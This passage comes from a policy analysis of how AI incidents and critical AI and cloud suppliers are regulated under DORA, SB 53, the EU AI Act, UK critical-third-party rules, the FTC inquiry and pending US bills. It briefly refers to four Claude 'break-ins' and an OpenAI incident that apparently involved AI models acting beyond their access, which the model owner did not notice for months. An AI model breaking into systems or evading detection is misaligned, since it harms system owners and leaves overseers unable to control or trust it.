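DORA has the tightest timetable. If the insurer operates in the EU, notices its fault at 9 am on Monday and classifies it as major at 1 pm, the first report is due by 5 pm. A second report is due within 72 hours of the first, and a final one within a month of the second. Few firms will know the cause by Monday afternoon, so the first report should contain only what is certain. An outage can clearly count as an incident, but it is less clear that the withdrawal of a model does, because DORA defines an incident as something that compromises the security of a firm's systems.

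The four Claude break-ins would probably not have been reportable under SB 53, because nobody was injured, the damage was far below the law's definition of catastrophe, and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything. The law also excludes incidents involving models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, however serious the incident. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below that threshold, according to the December post by Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan.

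OpenAI filed a report on the Hugging Face break-in, but commentators disagree about whether the EU AI Act required one. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, holds that it did, but that future incidents of this sort may fall outside the law. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the report was required. One difficulty is that the Act mostly regulates models that a company has put on the market, and this incident involved an unreleased one. In November the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

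All these reports go to authorities, so a customer cannot rely on them to learn of a provider's incident. California exempts the reports from its public records law and plans to publish only an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027. A customer that wants to hear of incidents promptly needs a notification clause in its contract with the provider.

### Direct oversight of critical suppliers

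Financial authorities in the UK and the EU can also supervise some suppliers directly. In the UK, HM Treasury may designate a company as a critical third party if its failure would threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers) and the FCA then oversee the company together.

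A designated supplier must map the resources behind its most important services to the sector and test whether those services would survive severe disruption. It must also report major incidents to the regulators and affected firms, and plan for an orderly end to its services. The regulators can demand information and, in serious cases, restrict what the supplier sells to financial firms.

Oversight of the first four companies began on 13 July 2026, according to *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the November additions brought the total to nine. The regulators have not yet decided how to recover the cost of this work, and comments are due by 19 January 2027 (Financial News, *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing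 cloud providers*, 2026).

DORA has a similar arrangement. The three EU-level financial authorities designate critical technology suppliers, and one of them leads the oversight of each supplier. The lead authority can inspect a supplier, make recommendations and penalise it for refusing to provide information, but it cannot force the supplier to follow the recommendations. As a last resort, national supervisors can make banks stop using the supplier.

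By December 2026, both regimes covered companies that supply foundation models, but as cloud suppliers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell access to models through their cloud businesses, were among the UK's first four designations and the 19 names on the EU's first list, published in November 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic were in neither group. It is less clear whether any specialist model developer was added later, because the EU authorities update their list every year, and BlackRock and Bloomberg account for only two of the UK's five additions in November 2026. A firm should check the current lists for its own provider.

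The practical difference could be large. A bank that uses Claude through Amazon's cloud gets the model from a supervised company. Amazon must test whether its own computers would survive a disruption, but it cannot keep Claude running if Anthropic withdraws the model, as Amazon's customers found in June.

Oversight may make a provider fail less often, but it does not create another supplier. If a bank has no fallback for its fraud model, its payments still stop when the provider fails. Both regimes also cover only finance, so a hospital that depends on the same model has no equivalent protection.

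UK regulators say their oversight of technology suppliers complements the rules for individual firms and does not replace them. International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services* reports that firms remain responsible for checking their suppliers, managing the risk and planning for contingencies. This division is reasonable because only the regulators can examine a supplier on behalf of thousands of firms, while each firm must prepare its own fallback. The arrangement does not help much when every adequate substitute depends on the same cloud. The oversight is limited to finance because of the regulators' legal powers, although a hospital will benefit if a supplier fixes a fault in a service that both sectors use.

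Reed and colleagues argue more generally that supervision after the fact stops being an effective way to manage risk when AI systems act on their own, and that regulators need to take a more active part. Microsoft, one of the designated companies, funded the project behind their paper. But the argument fits the four break-ins, which even the company that owned the models did not notice for months.

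### The response in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in mid-October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. The subpoenas sought documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives later that month. The inquiry needs no new law because the FTC is using its existing power over unfair and deceptive practices. Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and to changes in how it designs its models.

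In early December, Congress had three major proposals before it, none of which had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
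- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm outsiders. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

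Few of the measures on either side of the Atlantic deal with both capability jumps and dependence on providers:

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Capability jumps | Dependence on providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act reports on general-purpose models | In force | Partly, once harm has occurred | No |
| AI Act reports on high-risk systems | Enacted, but not yet applicable | No | No |
| SB 53 | In force | Partly, through incident reports and published safety frameworks | No |
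| DORA incident reports | In force | No | Partly, by revealing shared failures |
| UK and EU oversight of critical suppliers | In force | No | Yes, within finance |
| FTC inquiry | Under way, under existing law | Not directly | No |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts | Proposals | Yes | No |

The three American proposals could make dependence more dangerous, because a government that can block a model can also take it away from firms that use it. The June directive removed Fable 5 three days after its release, when customers had already built it into their work. If a regulator instead refused approval before release, as the MONITOR Act would allow, it would disappoint those customers but not interrupt any service.
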